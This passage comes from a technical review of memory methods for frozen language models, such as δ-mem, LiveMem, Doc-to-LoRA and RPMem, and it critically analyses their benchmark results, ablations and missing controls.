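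Some of that gain probably comes from shorter answers. SmolLM3 alone got an exact match on only 1.67% of HotpotQA questions, but its F1 was 14.40%, so it probably often put the right words in a longer sentence. With δ-mem, its exact-match score rose to between 24.90% and 31.61%. Context2LoRA, a competing method whose added weights stay fixed during use, reached 30.28%. Both methods may have taught the model to answer briefly, which could also explain part of Jeong's scores.

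A larger state made little difference. Qwen3-8B averaged 50.68% with the per-token version, 50.86% with the per-message version and 50.84% with four states. On the smaller Qwen model, quadrupling the state raised LoCoMo by 2.6 points over the per-token version and lowered HotpotQA by about the same amount. Lei and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences of this size may be due to chance. DeCLaRe Lab's *δ-mem* (2026), the group's own explainer, attributes the improvement to how the memory is organised, not simply to extra parameters. The experiments don't separate the effect of the stored content from that of the trained adapter well enough to show whether this is right.

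### Where the correction enters

Lei and colleagues also tried correcting other parts of the attention step and attaching the memory to only some of the layers. They scored each version by averaging its HotpotQA exact match and LoCoMo F1. The plain model's average is 41.57%.

| Parts corrected, all layers | Score | Layers used, query and output corrected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys only | 42.19 | First 12 | 44.39 |
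| Values only | 44.24 | Middle 12 | 46.66 |
| Queries only | 44.51 | Last 12 | 44.06 |
| Output only | 47.05 | All 36 | 47.97 |
| Queries and output | 47.97 | | |
| Queries, keys, values and output | 48.05 | | |

Correcting only the output gains 5.5 points, compared with 6.4 for the standard version, which corrects two parts. Correcting all four parts adds less than a tenth of a point, so the team kept the simpler two-part version. When only a third of the layers have a memory, the middle third works best. *Memorizing Transformers* likewise found that a store works slightly better in the middle of a network. Lei and colleagues suggest that the early layers handle details that are too local, and that too little computation follows the last layers for the signal to take effect.

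These scores also come from tests where the text was in the model's context. Without it, the query correction can redirect attention only to the question and the answer so far. Facts from the text would then have to reach the model mainly through the output correction, which has eight directions per layer.

### Scores with the text removed

In the most informative test, Lei and colleagues removed the source text at question time and left the model with only the state. HotpotQA exact match rose from 0.08% without a memory to 6.48%, and F1 rose from 8.27% to 15.20%. The LoCoMo score rose from 3.49% to 8.05%. Giving the plain model the full conversation raises its LoCoMo score to 40.79%, so the state provided about an eighth of that gain.

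Even that share may be an overestimate. About 80% of HotpotQA's questions are "bridge" questions, where the model has to find one fact in order to look up another. δ-mem got 3.97% of these right, which implies it got about 16% of the rest right. The rest are comparison questions, which name the two things to compare, so the answer is often "yes", "no" or one of the two names, and a model can guess it. These questions account for about half of the overall gain.

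The baseline of 0.08% is also suspiciously low. A model that attempted the questions would get some yes-or-no ones right by luck and others right from pretraining, since the questions come from Wikipedia. Given no text, the plain model probably declined to answer or answered in full sentences. A state that only made it give short answers would raise the score.

Swapping in a state written from a different text would separate the two effects, as it would for Jeong's designs, but the paper describes no such control. It also doesn't describe a run with an empty state, though the plain model comes close to one. A matrix of zeros produces a readout of zero and leaves the frozen model's output unchanged, unlike Jeong's blank entries. A run that started with an empty state would differ from the plain model only because δ-mem writes the question into the state as it reads it, which could change the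 answer without any stored history.

*Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) applies the empty-state control to a small made-up task with 32 possible answers, where guessing scores about 3%. Setting one of the model's two matrix states to zero just before the question cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 3.4%, 0.1% and 0.02% in three runs. Setting the other state to zero changed almost nothing, so the first state held the information.

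### Recall or steering

A stored state can supply a specific fact, such as the name of the user's dog, or steer the model towards a kind of answer, such as vegetarian recipes or one-word replies. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, tested both with a memory that also uses the delta rule but needs no training. The memory records how a remark changes the hidden states of three late layers and adds that change back in a later conversation on a similar topic.

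Two frozen Qwen3.5 models used the stored fact correctly in at most 15% and 12% of replies, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt. When the memory was applied at a higher strength, most replies turned into loops such as "I Pepper Pepper Pepper". Jumle did run the missing kind of control, and found that a random vector, a memory of a different remark and a memory of a neutral sentence never produced the right fact.

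Recall of broad preferences was somewhat better. At moderate strength, the memory moved replies towards the user's preference by 0.20 points for the smaller model and 0.11 for the larger, on a scale from −1 to 1. With the remark in the prompt, the shifts were 0.72 and 0.81. Doubling the strength made 61% of the smaller model's replies and 41% of the larger model's incoherent, according to the language model that graded them.

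Jumle's explanation is that a model with a remark in its context works out what the remark means for each question separately. The stored change is a single average of those effects, so it keeps only what is the same for every question. The average can even reverse the remark's meaning. When Jumle computed the change by comparing "I can't stand jazz music" with similar remarks about other kinds of music, the memory kept the topic but lost the dislike, and the models recommended jazz. Comparing the remark with "I'm a huge jazz fan" instead preserved the dislike.

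δ-mem is less rigid, because it computes a new readout for every token and trains its adapter to use it. Still, its results lean the same way: the largest gain comes on learning a task from examples, where a general push towards the right kind of answer could help on every question, while single facts mostly disappear with the text. In a separate comparison, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *MemOnce*, measured 16.88% for δ-mem on LoCoMo, against 69.55% for a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights that read the whole conversation.

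## Does the state still help after the text has left the context?

Training barely teaches a model to use an added state while the relevant text is still in its context. Suppose a training example contains "I like reading" and then "What do I like?", and the frozen model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.98 by attending to the first sentence. The loss is $-\log p$, and its gradient with respect to the correct answer's score is $-(1-p)$, or −0.02. If the first sentence has left the context, the probability might fall to 0.05, which makes the gradient −0.95, almost fifty times as large. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a robot's camera images in *MemJev*. While every image is visible, the state does not need to store the earlier ones.

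Liu and colleagues set three conditions for a state to count as memory: the system updates it as input arrives, it survives a change of context, and the information in it affects what the model does later. Cartridges fail the first condition because they don't change during use. An attention cache fails the second when the context window moves past the cached text. The third is the hardest to check, since a state can change with every token and last for months without affecting a single answer. In the usual test, which *GradMem* (2026) calls context removal, the model answers from the question and the memory alone.

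### A recurrent branch beside each attention layer

LiveMem, which Liu and colleagues released in August 2026, adds a second branch to every layer of a frozen Qwen3-4B. The branch receives the same hidden states as the attention step, and the layer adds the two results:

$$o_t = a_t + r_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the ordinary attention output for token $t$, which depends on the text still in the window, and $r_t$ is what the branch reads from its state. Each layer holds 32 separate state matrices of 128 rows and 128 columns. For every token, the branch computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$ and updates each matrix $S$:

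$$\bar{S}_t = \text{Diag}(e^{g_t})\,S_{t-1}$$

$$\rho_t = w_t \odot v_t - \bar{S}_t^\top (b_t \odot k_t)$$

$$S_t = \bar{S}_t + k_t\,\rho_t^\top, \qquad r_t = S_t^\top q_t$$

The first line applies forgetting through $g_t$, whose numbers are zero or negative, so each row keeps its strength or shrinks. The second line computes the change by taking the new value, scaled by the write gate $w_t$, and subtracting what the state already returns for this key, scaled by the erase gate $b_t$. The third line writes this change to the state and reads the updated state.

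This is the Gated DeltaNet-2 rule from the previous section. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, gave erasing and writing separate gates because a single gate ties together two decisions that need not agree. If the key has length 1, each gate has one value throughout and nothing fades, then reading the key back gives $(1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + w\,v_{\text{new}}$. Ideal gates would treat four remarks that follow "I like reading" like this:

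| Next remark | Erase gate | Write gate | What the key returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I've given up reading for hiking" | 1 | 1 | Hiking |
| "I like hiking too" | 0 | 1 | Reading and hiking |
| "Forget what I said about reading" | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| "OK, thanks" | 0 | 0 | Reading |

A rule with one shared gate can produce only the first and last rows.

The complete state has 18.9 million numbers, as many as Qwen3-4B's attention cache holds for 256 tokens. With a 32,000-token window, the state has to replace about 83,000 evicted tokens of a typical LongMemEval history. Because the branch updates at every token, a fact from the start of that history still has half its strength at the end only if $g_t$ averages about −0.000006 on the rows that hold it.

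The adapter is also much larger than the earlier ones. Based on the dimensions Liu and colleagues give, the branch's query, key, value and output matrices have about 1.5 billion weights across the 36 layers, compared with 4.9 million for the standard δ-mem and about 4 billion for Qwen3-4B itself. The query, key and value matrices start as copies of the frozen model's own, and the output matrix starts at zero, so the branch has no effect before training.

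### Training with most of the history evicted

LiveMem's window is a first-in-first-out queue of chunks, and the branch processes each chunk before the system evicts it. Liu and colleagues evict text this way during both training and use. In the reinforcement stage, only 8,192 tokens of a 32,000- to 64,000-token prompt remain visible.

Training has two stages. In supervised training, the loss covers only the words of the answer:

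$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p(x_t \mid C_t, S_t)$$

$A$ is the set of answer positions, $C_t$ the visible text and $S_t$ the state. The gradient passes back through the branch's updates, so the write side learns too, unlike in Jeong's designs. The first 100 steps use long documents, and the next 500 use a mixture of question answering, classification and prompts with several questions. Each step uses roughly a million tokens, for a total of about 600 million.

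In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes eight responses to each prompt and receives a reward for each:

$$R = a + 0.5\,[\text{all correct}] - 0.5\,[\text{wrong format}]$$

Here $a$ is the share of questions answered correctly, and the bonus applies only to prompts with several questions. Seven correct answers out of ten get a reward of 0.7, and ten get 1.5. Training then makes responses that score above their group's average more likely. According to the model page for the released checkpoint, Hugging Face's *LiveMem-RL*, the Qwen3 weights stayed frozen during this stage.

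### Scores with a limited window

Liu and colleagues limited the visible text to 32,000 tokens, or 8,000 for LoCoMo and the Wikipedia questions. The plain model and δ-mem lost any text beyond the limit. The retrieval system searched the stored text, the recurrent-note system repeatedly rewrote a text note, and Context2LoRA trained a small weight change on each history. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The first two rows are recalculated from the individual benchmarks.

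| Tasks | Plain Qwen3-4B | Retrieval | Recurrent note | Context2LoRA | δ-mem | LiveMem, supervised | LiveMem, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, one question | 70.8 | 21.1 | 69.2 | 18.1 | 72.0 | 63.1 | 64.6 |
| Wikipedia, 5 or 10 questions at once | 28.8 | – | 20.8 | 0.7 | 20.3 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Conversations | 21.9 | 34.8 | 22.0 | 13.0 | 21.9 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| Learning from examples | 62.2 | 51.3 | 10.9 | 73.9 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
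| Long documents | 28.2 | 35.8 | 34.8 | 16.7 | 29.1 | 34.3 | 37.6 |
| All benchmarks | 45.8 | 38.9 | 28.1 | 32.7 | 45.1 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

LiveMem has the best overall average, and half of its 6.1-point lead over the plain model comes from the three benchmarks with several questions per prompt. Retrieval's average covers only the other 15 benchmarks, where LiveMem scores 52.8% and the plain model 49.2%. The retrieval baseline was also weak on two of the Wikipedia benchmarks because it fetched only one document, and those questions usually need two.

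On single Wikipedia questions, LiveMem scores about 6 points below the plain model. The articles for one question should fit in the window, so the state adds no information and the trained branch only lowers the score. Jeong calls a similar loss with an empty memory an "adapter tax". The size of LiveMem's loss is uncertain, because the plain model's score falls from 70.8% to 57.2% when the limit rises to 256,000 tokens, while LiveMem's stays at 64.6%. A higher limit should not affect text that already fits, and Liu and colleagues do not explain the drop.

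δ-mem's column says little about its memory, because its released code cuts off text beyond the limit before the state can record it.

### How much of the gain comes from stored history

Unlike the plain model, LiveMem has a state built from the evicted text and a large trained branch that also changes how the model handles visible text. To separate the effects of the two, Liu and colleagues also run LiveMem with an empty state and only the recent text. The table adds their results with up to 256,000 tokens visible. All LiveMem scores are for the version after reinforcement learning.

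| Benchmark | Plain model, recent text | LiveMem, recent text only | LiveMem, with stored history | LiveMem, up to 256,000 tokens visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Wiki-MQ | 33.6 | 54.5 | 58.7 | 65.3 |
| LoCoMo | 25.5 | 29.9 | 31.4 | 59.9 |
| LongMemEval | 22.4 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Banking | 77.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| ∞Bench-QA | 11.7 | 22.2 | 25.1 | 41.9 |
| NarrativeQA | 31.3 | 35.7 | 37.1 | 41.2 |

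2Wiki-MQ packs ten sets of articles into one prompt and asks ten questions at the end. LiveMem beats the plain model by 25.1 points on this benchmark, and still leads by 20.9 points without its stored history. Across the six benchmarks, its average lead is 12.5 points, of which the stored history contributes about 2. For the version with supervised training only, the history's contribution ranges from −1.0 points on LongMemEval to +3.9 on 2Wiki-MQ.

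Only the 2Wiki-MQ result is clearly larger than chance variation. The test has 4,000 questions, so 4.2 points is about 170 extra correct answers. On LongMemEval, 0.8 points is four questions out of 500.

Training has a large effect because the training mixture includes prompts with several questions and draws on 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, which also supply test questions. LiveMem still leads on multi-question prompts when the model can see everything, and eviction cannot be the cause of that difference. With up to 256,000 tokens visible, LiveMem scores 71.8% on the multi-question version of HotpotQA, compared with 36.1% for the plain model.

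The last two columns show how much the state leaves out. On LoCoMo, LiveMem loses 30.0 points when its window is limited, and the stored history restores 1.5 of them. On 2Wiki-MQ, it loses 10.8 points, and the stored history restores 4.2.

Even these small gains may not come entirely from the state. In a history of 115,000 tokens with a window of 32,000, a fact stated at token 60,000 leaves the window around token 92,000. But the model processed the messages between tokens 83,000 and 92,000 while the fact was still in the window. It keeps their keys and values until the end, and these may contain traces of the fact. The run without history starts from the recent text, so it has no such traces. A run that keeps the attention cache but sets the state to zero would separate the effect of the state from that of the cache, but Liu and colleagues do not report one.

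### Questions whose evidence has left the window

Liu and colleagues also looked separately at the LongMemEval questions whose evidence lies entirely outside the window. On these, LiveMem scores more than ten points higher than the plain model and δ-mem, whose accuracy is extremely low. This difference seems hard to reconcile with an average gain of 0.8 points from stored history.

Dilution explains part of the difference, since the history can help only when evidence is missing from the window. Wu and colleagues placed the evidence sessions at random among unrelated ones, and most questions need more than one of them. With 32,000 of 115,000 tokens visible, a single session is outside the window 72% of the time, and two sessions are both outside about 52% of the time. All the evidence is therefore probably outside the window for around half of the 500 questions.

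Dilution doesn't fully explain this, though. A ten-point gap on 250 questions is 25 correct answers, which would raise the overall score by 5 points. The stored history adds only four correct answers overall. For the history to account for the whole gap, it would have to reduce LiveMem's correct answers on the remaining questions by about 21.

The more likely explanation is that the two comparisons use different baselines. The ten-point gap is between LiveMem and models without its training, and Liu and colleagues give no score on the evicted group for LiveMem without history. Over the whole benchmark, training alone adds 7.0 points, or 35 answers, and some of those could be in the evicted group. A trained model can gain there by guessing. Reinforcement learning gave a wrong answer the same reward as "I don't know", so guessing raised the average reward if it was sometimes right.

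Liu and colleagues also moved the evidence farther and farther from the context window, and accuracy declined only slightly. A durable state would keep accuracy fairly stable, but so would guessing, which doesn't depend on distance. Only the slight decline suggests that the model used stored evidence. Testing LiveMem without history at the same distances would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from guessing.

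### Clearing and swapping the state

Park and colleagues ran more of these controls on a different kind of system. Their model takes images from a robot's camera and chooses the robot's next step, such as picking which of several shuffled cups hides a cube. It has 9 billion weights and receives only the last eight images, which cover 6.4 seconds. Earlier images can reach it only through a state that follows a version of the delta rule. They froze its vision encoder and the separate policy that moves the robot but adapted its language layers with LoRA, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a frozen language model.

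| Condition | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| State intact | 57.3 |
| No new images written after the demonstration video | 39.5 |
| State taken from another episode of the same task | 36.6 |
| State cleared and rebuilt from the last eight images | 26.8 |
| Separate model trained without a state | 38.2 |

Swapping the state lowers performance here by 20.7 points, a drop that reflects the loss of information about the particular episode. The tests of Jeong's designs, δ-mem and LiveMem all lack this control.

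The last two rows show why clearing the state can exaggerate its value. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (2026) separates a model's dependence on its memory, the performance lost when the memory is set to zero, from the memory's utility, the performance gained over a model trained with only the recent text. The dependence is 30.5 points and the utility 19.1, because a model trained without a state performs better than one that suddenly loses it. LiveMem's runs without history have the same weakness. An equally large branch trained without a carried state might beat them, in which case LiveMem's history would add less than 2 points.

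Park and colleagues also measured how often the model picked the correct step as time passed after the demonstration video. While the end of the video was still visible, the model was right at least 94% of the time. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video, it was right 70.6% of the time with the state and 30.6% with the state cleared. Their set-up probably made remembering easier, because the model chose from a list of options and half of the progress questions generated during training relied on evidence outside the window.

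### Exact details

LiveMem's state does not preserve arbitrary strings. Needle-in-a-haystack tests ask a model to find a short passage hidden in a long text. With up to 256,000 tokens visible, the systems score 86% or more. With 32,000 visible, the plain model, δ-mem and LiveMem get the same score as one another on each of the four versions of the test, between 18% and 23%, probably because they can find only needles still in the window. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that their rule did especially well on such tests in models trained from scratch, so the rule can hold this kind of detail to some extent. LiveMem may not have learned to do so from its short training on questions and documents.

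Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *IndexMem*, handle evicted text differently, also with a frozen model. A small trained network scores the tokens and keeps the important ones in the attention cache, while the rest go into a fixed-size state. The state's job is to replace the missing part of each layer's attention output:

$$L = \lVert o_{\text{full}} - o_{\text{kept}} - g(q)\,m(q) \rVert^2$$

Here $o_{\text{full}}$ is the output with the whole cache, $o_{\text{kept}}$ the output with only the retained tokens, $m(q)$ the readout for query $q$, and $g(q)$ a gate. This loss gives every layer a target, so training does not require questions that depend on the evicted text.

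Yang and colleagues found that the state improved scores on LongBench, a set of long-text tasks, mostly when the system evicted more than half of the cache. They also observed that trained weights without a state that changes during use often learn an average correction for the data set. Much of the gain from LiveMem's branch may likewise come from a fixed correction.

The scoring network has an advantage over a conversation memory because it receives the question before selecting what to keep. For exact details, Liu and colleagues recommend combining LiveMem with retrieval.

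### Adapting the main model as well

Liu and colleagues found that also training the frozen model, by adding LoRA to its original attention path, did not raise the average score across seven benchmarks. Training the full branch alone averaged 45.3%, training the branch only through LoRA averaged 44.6%, and training the full branch plus LoRA on the main model averaged 44.5%. The third version gained 6 points on one classification task but lost 5.1 on questions about events in books and 3.1 on 2Wiki-MQ.

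Liu and colleagues suspect that the LoRA weights on the main path learned things that the state should have carried. They prefer the full branch because they consider it more stable. However, on LongMemEval, the benchmark closest to a personal assistant, LoRA on the branch scored 36.2% and the full branch scored 28.6%, even though the LoRA adapter is much smaller. The full branch's LoCoMo score is uncertain, since they list it as 23.4% in this comparison and 29.5% in their main results.

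Training on long documents first also raised accuracy on Banking from 77% to 88%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to these documents opening the branch before the model has to use it for recall.

### Keeping the state while releasing the cache

The software that serves LiveMem stores the attention cache and the state separately. It divides the cache into pages of 32 tokens. When a chunk leaves the window, the software frees that chunk's pages and keeps the pages for the system prompt and the recent text. Freeing these pages does not affect the state, which has its own slot. At each step, the software loads the state from the slot, runs the same update as in training, and writes the result back.

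When the software reads a long prompt, it normally processes many tokens at once. If a batch crossed an eviction boundary, some tokens could lose access to text that should still be in their context, so the software ends each batch at the next boundary.

LiveMem stores the state at 32 bits per number, so it takes about 75 MB, compared with about 4.7 GB for the cache of 32,000 visible tokens. A new request starts with a state of zeros, and the software frees the slot when the reply is complete. This keeps one user's information out of another user's request, but the state is also lost when the session ends, even though it survives the eviction of text within a request. Liu and colleagues fed each test history to the model as one continuous input.

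A single stream also has a maximum length, because retained tokens keep their original position numbers and Qwen3-4B's positions stop at 262,144. The state could continue to update past that point, but the frozen model would be using positions outside its configured range. At 30,000 tokens a day, a user would reach this limit in less than nine days.

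## Can sessions be stored as small changes to the weights?

A system can also store a session as a LoRA, a small removable change to the weights that takes up no room in the context window. However, training a LoRA normally takes minutes or hours, which is too slow if the system has to train one whenever a user mentions a hobby.

### Turning one document into a LoRA

One way to put a document into a LoRA is context distillation, which follows the same idea as the self-study used for cartridges but trains a weight change instead of a cache:

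$$\min_{\Delta W}\ \text{KL}\big(p(y \mid x, c)\ \Vert\ p_{\Delta W}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $c$ is the document, $x$ a question, $y$ an answer and $\Delta W$ the weight change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they match.

In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) found that distilling one short passage took more than 100 seconds, so they trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to produce the LoRA in a single pass. A frozen Gemma 2 model reads the document. At each layer, eight trained query vectors attend to the document's hidden states, and each result becomes one row of $A$ and one column of $B$, which gives a LoRA of rank 8.

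On questions about short passages, the model with this LoRA reached 82.5% of the score it gets with the passage in view. On longer documents it reached 85.7%, and making the LoRA took 0.2 seconds. Distillation with 25 generated questions reached 74.5% and took 465 seconds.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHINE*, built a similar system for Qwen3-8B. They first trained it on 6 billion tokens of text, requiring the model to reproduce each passage from its LoRA alone. On questions about short web passages, Qwen3-8B scored an F1 of 23.2% without the passage, 55.6% with the LoRA and 69.4% with the passage in its context. On one set of two-step questions, the model scored higher with the LoRA than with the full text, 60.2% to 48.7%. A LoRA can't contain more information than the text it came from, so part of that score must come from training on the expected style of answer. Charakorn and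 colleagues noticed the same effect in an older method, which scored a high F1 by answering briefly but got fewer facts right.

Both systems split a long text into chunks, make a LoRA for each, and stack the results:

$$BA = [B_1 \cdots B_K]\begin{bmatrix}A_1\\ \vdots\\ A_K\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} B_kA_k$$

Stacking let the Gemma model find a number hidden in 40,000 tokens of text, five times its context window. But when stacking is used to remember conversations, the LoRA grows with every session, and adding a new session's changes doesn't replace earlier ones. If session 1 contains "I like reading" and session 9 contains "I've given up reading for hiking", the model gets both changes at full strength.

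### Merging sessions before making the LoRA

*RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, September 2026) merges the sessions, then makes one LoRA from the result. Its main version works with a frozen Qwen3-8B.

A separate frozen model, ModernBERT, reads each session $c_t$. A trained compressor then turns ModernBERT's hidden states into a table $q_t$ of fixed size, with eight vectors of 512 numbers for each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. That makes 147,456 numbers, as many as Qwen3-8B's attention cache holds for two tokens. The first session's table becomes the memory, so $h_1 = q_1$. After that, a gate merges each new session into the memory:

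$$z_t = \sigma([h_{t-1};\, q_t]\,W_g + b_g), \qquad h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot q_t$$

The gate $z_t$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each number in the memory. A value near 1 keeps the old number, and a value near 0 replaces it. A trained decoder turns $h_t$ into two thin matrices per layer, and the system adds their product to the last matrix of the layer's feed-forward step:

$$\tilde{W} = W + \gamma\, B_tA_t$$

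When the user asks a question, the model sees only the question and answers with the changed weights.

Suppose every gate value is 0.9 and the user says "I like reading" in session 1. That session starts with a weight of 100%, which falls to $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%, after 20 more sessions. Session 2 starts at 10% and falls to 1.4% by then, so a constant gate gives the first session nine times the weight of the second. The latest session has a weight of 10%.

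The trained gate retains less on average, with a mean value of 0.67 in one set of tests. The mean alone doesn't determine how much of session 1 remains, because the gate can have a different value for each number in the memory. After 20 more sessions, only 0.03% of session 1 would remain if every gate value were 0.67, but about 18% would remain if half were 0.95 and half 0.39, which has the same mean.

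Zhao and colleagues measured how much of a session's contribution remains after later sessions. A session that introduces a new area of preference, such as travel, keeps 12.1% of its original contribution after five more sessions and 8.1% after ten. A session that only adds detail to a known area keeps 5.8% after five and 2.8% after ten. New sessions also overwrite earlier sessions in the same area more than those in other areas. In one comparison, earlier sessions in the same area kept 46% of their contribution after an update, while those in other areas kept 82%.

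### Two stages of training

The first stage trains the compressor and the decoder. Zhao and colleagues gathered about 671,000 sessions, including chats, task dialogues and coding work, and paired each with ten questions and answers. Qwen3-8B reads a session and a question, and the software records the probabilities of the 32 most likely tokens at each point in the answer, plus the combined probability of the rest. The same model is then given the question and the LoRA, but not the session, and training brings its probabilities closer to the recorded ones.

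For example, after reading "I like reading", the model might give "reading" a probability of 0.8, "books" 0.15 and everything else 0.05. If the model with the LoRA gives them 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the loss is

$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.1} + 0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.5} \approx 0.50$$

The complete system scored 85.5% on the main benchmark when trained to match the probabilities and 61.2% when trained only on the words of the reference answer. The probabilities also show which other answers would have been reasonable, unlike a single reference answer.

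The second stage trains only the gate, which has 524,800 parameters. The system processes a user's whole history, produces the LoRA and answers a multiple-choice question. The gradient then passes back through the frozen model and decoder to the gate. Zhao and colleagues train a separate gate for each benchmark, using its training split. Training the gate on one of the main benchmark's training splits takes 13 minutes on one GPU, whereas the first stage takes about 338 GPU-hours.

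### Scores on three preference benchmarks

Zhao and colleagues compare RPMem with Metis, which has a different kind of memory. *Metis* (2026) adds a memory matrix to some layers of Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Trained components select hidden states, turn them into keys and values, and write them to the matrix with a gated delta rule, from the same family as the rules in δ-mem and LiveMem. A separate attention step reads the matrix, and the layer combines the result with its ordinary attention output. All weights stay frozen during use. The Metis team describes the system as early research and does not expect it to replace external memory completely.

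PERMA, the main benchmark, has ten simulated users whose preferences emerge and change over many sessions, and each question has eight possible answers. PersonaMem-v2 is the benchmark of 1,000 simulated users described earlier. Each PrefEval test has one stated or implied preference and a question about it after 10, 70 or 300 turns of unrelated conversation. LightMem is a system that stores notes as text. All scores are percentages, and a dash marks a score omitted from this comparison.

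| Benchmark | RPMem | Metis-9B | Full history in context | LightMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERMA | 85.52 | 80.20 | 72.54 | 48.44 |
| PersonaMem-v2 | 40.22 | 29.64 | 31.10 | 30.46 |
| PrefEval, 10 turns | 69.81 | – | – | 81.30 |
| PrefEval, 70 turns | 72.41 | 39.07 | 45.00 | 79.07 |
| PrefEval, 300 turns | 74.81 | – | – | 73.52 |

RPMem's lead over LightMem at 300 turns is seven questions out of 540, and in a separate comparison it was two questions. RPMem's score rises by five points as more unrelated conversation follows the preference. Unrelated turns can't add information about the preference, so something other than better retention must cause the rise, perhaps the way training balanced the three conversation lengths.

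The PERMA comparison with Metis is uneven because Metis-9B builds on a newer model than Qwen3-8B and had no training on PERMA. When Zhao and colleagues built RPMem on the same Qwen3.5 model as Metis, its score rose to 94.6%, compared with 80.2% for Metis. They also trained the writing part of Metis on the same answer labels and tested it on one of PERMA's four main settings. Its score there rose from 80.5% to 87.0%, while RPMem scored 96.5%.

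### How much of the PERMA score is memory?

Because the gate was trained on PERMA's answers, it may have learned what a correct PERMA answer looks like as well as how to merge sessions. Qwen3-8B scores 61.5% on PERMA with no history, although random guessing would score 12.5%, so the answer options themselves contain strong clues. On three rewritten versions of PERMA, RPMem scored 87.9%, while a model that reads the benchmark's own annotations of the user's preferences scored 70.3%. The annotations may omit some detail, but a gap this large suggests that RPMem also learned to recognize correct answers.

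Scores by question timing support the same conclusion. PERMA asks some questions before the session that reveals the relevant preference, some right after it and some after further sessions. RPMem scored 86.7% right after that session, 86.5% after further sessions and 86.5% overall, so it probably scored about the same before the session. The plain model with the full history in context scored 76.3% and 77.2% at the two later points but 73.4% overall, so it presumably did worse before the session, as expected.

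A test with other compressors also supports this reading. When Zhao and colleagues averaged SHINE's memories of the sessions, the model scored 28.6% on PERMA. After they trained a gate on PERMA's answers, SHINE scored 84.3%, almost the same as RPMem. The gate could have learned to merge sessions well, to push the model towards PERMA's kind of answer, or both. A fixed LoRA trained on the same answers with no history would help to tell these apart. Zhao and colleagues' fixed LoRA scored about 60%, but they trained it on the dialogue in other users' histories instead of the answer labels.

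RPMem does store specific information. In one case study, Zhao and colleagues prepared two histories that differed in a single preference, followed by ten identical turns of other conversation. One user needed learning material that works without sight, and the other disliked audio and video. Asked for the best way to learn Python, the model chose audiobooks for the first user and printed books for the second, and it made the same choices when the order of the options was reversed. Both users also drove only cars with manual gearboxes, and the model recommended a manual rental car to both. This test resembles the swapped-state control in Park and colleagues' robot experiments, though it is only one example.

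A gate trained on one benchmark can still help on another, though less than a gate trained on that benchmark. With a gate trained on PERMA, RPMem scored 36.3% on PersonaMem-v2, where guessing scores 25%. It scored 40.2% with a gate trained on PersonaMem-v2, while putting the full history in context scored 31.1%.

Exact facts are much harder to store this way than preferences. On LoCoMo, RPMem scored 17.0% and Metis 16.8%, while the plain model scored 63.0% when it could read the sessions containing the evidence. A model can answer multiple-choice questions about preferences from a vague memory, because it only has to recognise the option that fits. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) uses a stricter test, a phone book of invented names and numbers, which a model can't know from pretraining or guess.

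### Why simpler ways of merging fail

Zhao and colleagues kept the same compressor and tried other ways of combining the sessions on PERMA:

| How the sessions are combined | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Stack every session's LoRA | 13.84 |
| Average the memories, then make one LoRA | 45.52 |
| Use only the latest session | 53.56 |
| Average the LoRA matrices | 54.21 |
| Trained gate | 85.52 |

Stacking scores barely better than guessing. The compressor learned to make each LoRA strong enough to work alone, so adding dozens of them produces a change far larger than any the model met in training. Averaging the matrices keeps the size under control but creates products of unrelated sessions. For two sessions,

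$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{1}{4}\left(B_1A_1 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1 + B_2A_2\right)$$

and the two middle terms correspond to nothing that the user said.

Every alternative scores below the 61.5% that the plain model gets without any history, so a badly merged memory is worse than none. The trained gate has an advantage in this comparison because it is the only method in the table that learned from PERMA's answers. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a simpler gate, with one value for the whole memory, on the same answers. It averaged 53.4% on two of PERMA's settings, while the full gate averaged 85.0%. A single value keeps or fades everything at once, so it can't replace an outdated hobby while preserving an allergy.

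### What the memory costs to use

RPMem takes about 0.04 seconds to add a session, whether it is the second or the sixty-fourth. It processes a PersonaMem-v2 question in 0.055 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds when the model reads a history of about 32,000 tokens.

The stored data for one user takes 36.6 MiB. Nearly all of this is the finished LoRA, which the decoder can rebuild from $h_t$ at any time. The memory itself takes only 0.56 MiB at four bytes per number. Half of the LoRA is the same for every user, because the decoder adds a rank-8 block that does not depend on the history. This block could also store a general habit of answering, so a test with an empty memory would have to keep it in place.

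RPMem has no filter to unload its LoRA when a question is unrelated to the stored memories, so the LoRA stays loaded, like a cartridge. With it loaded, average accuracy across ten users' memories fell from 72.0% to 70.1% on general knowledge, from 75.2% to 73.8% on school mathematics, and from 81.7% to 77.9% on instruction following.

### Moving a memory to a new model

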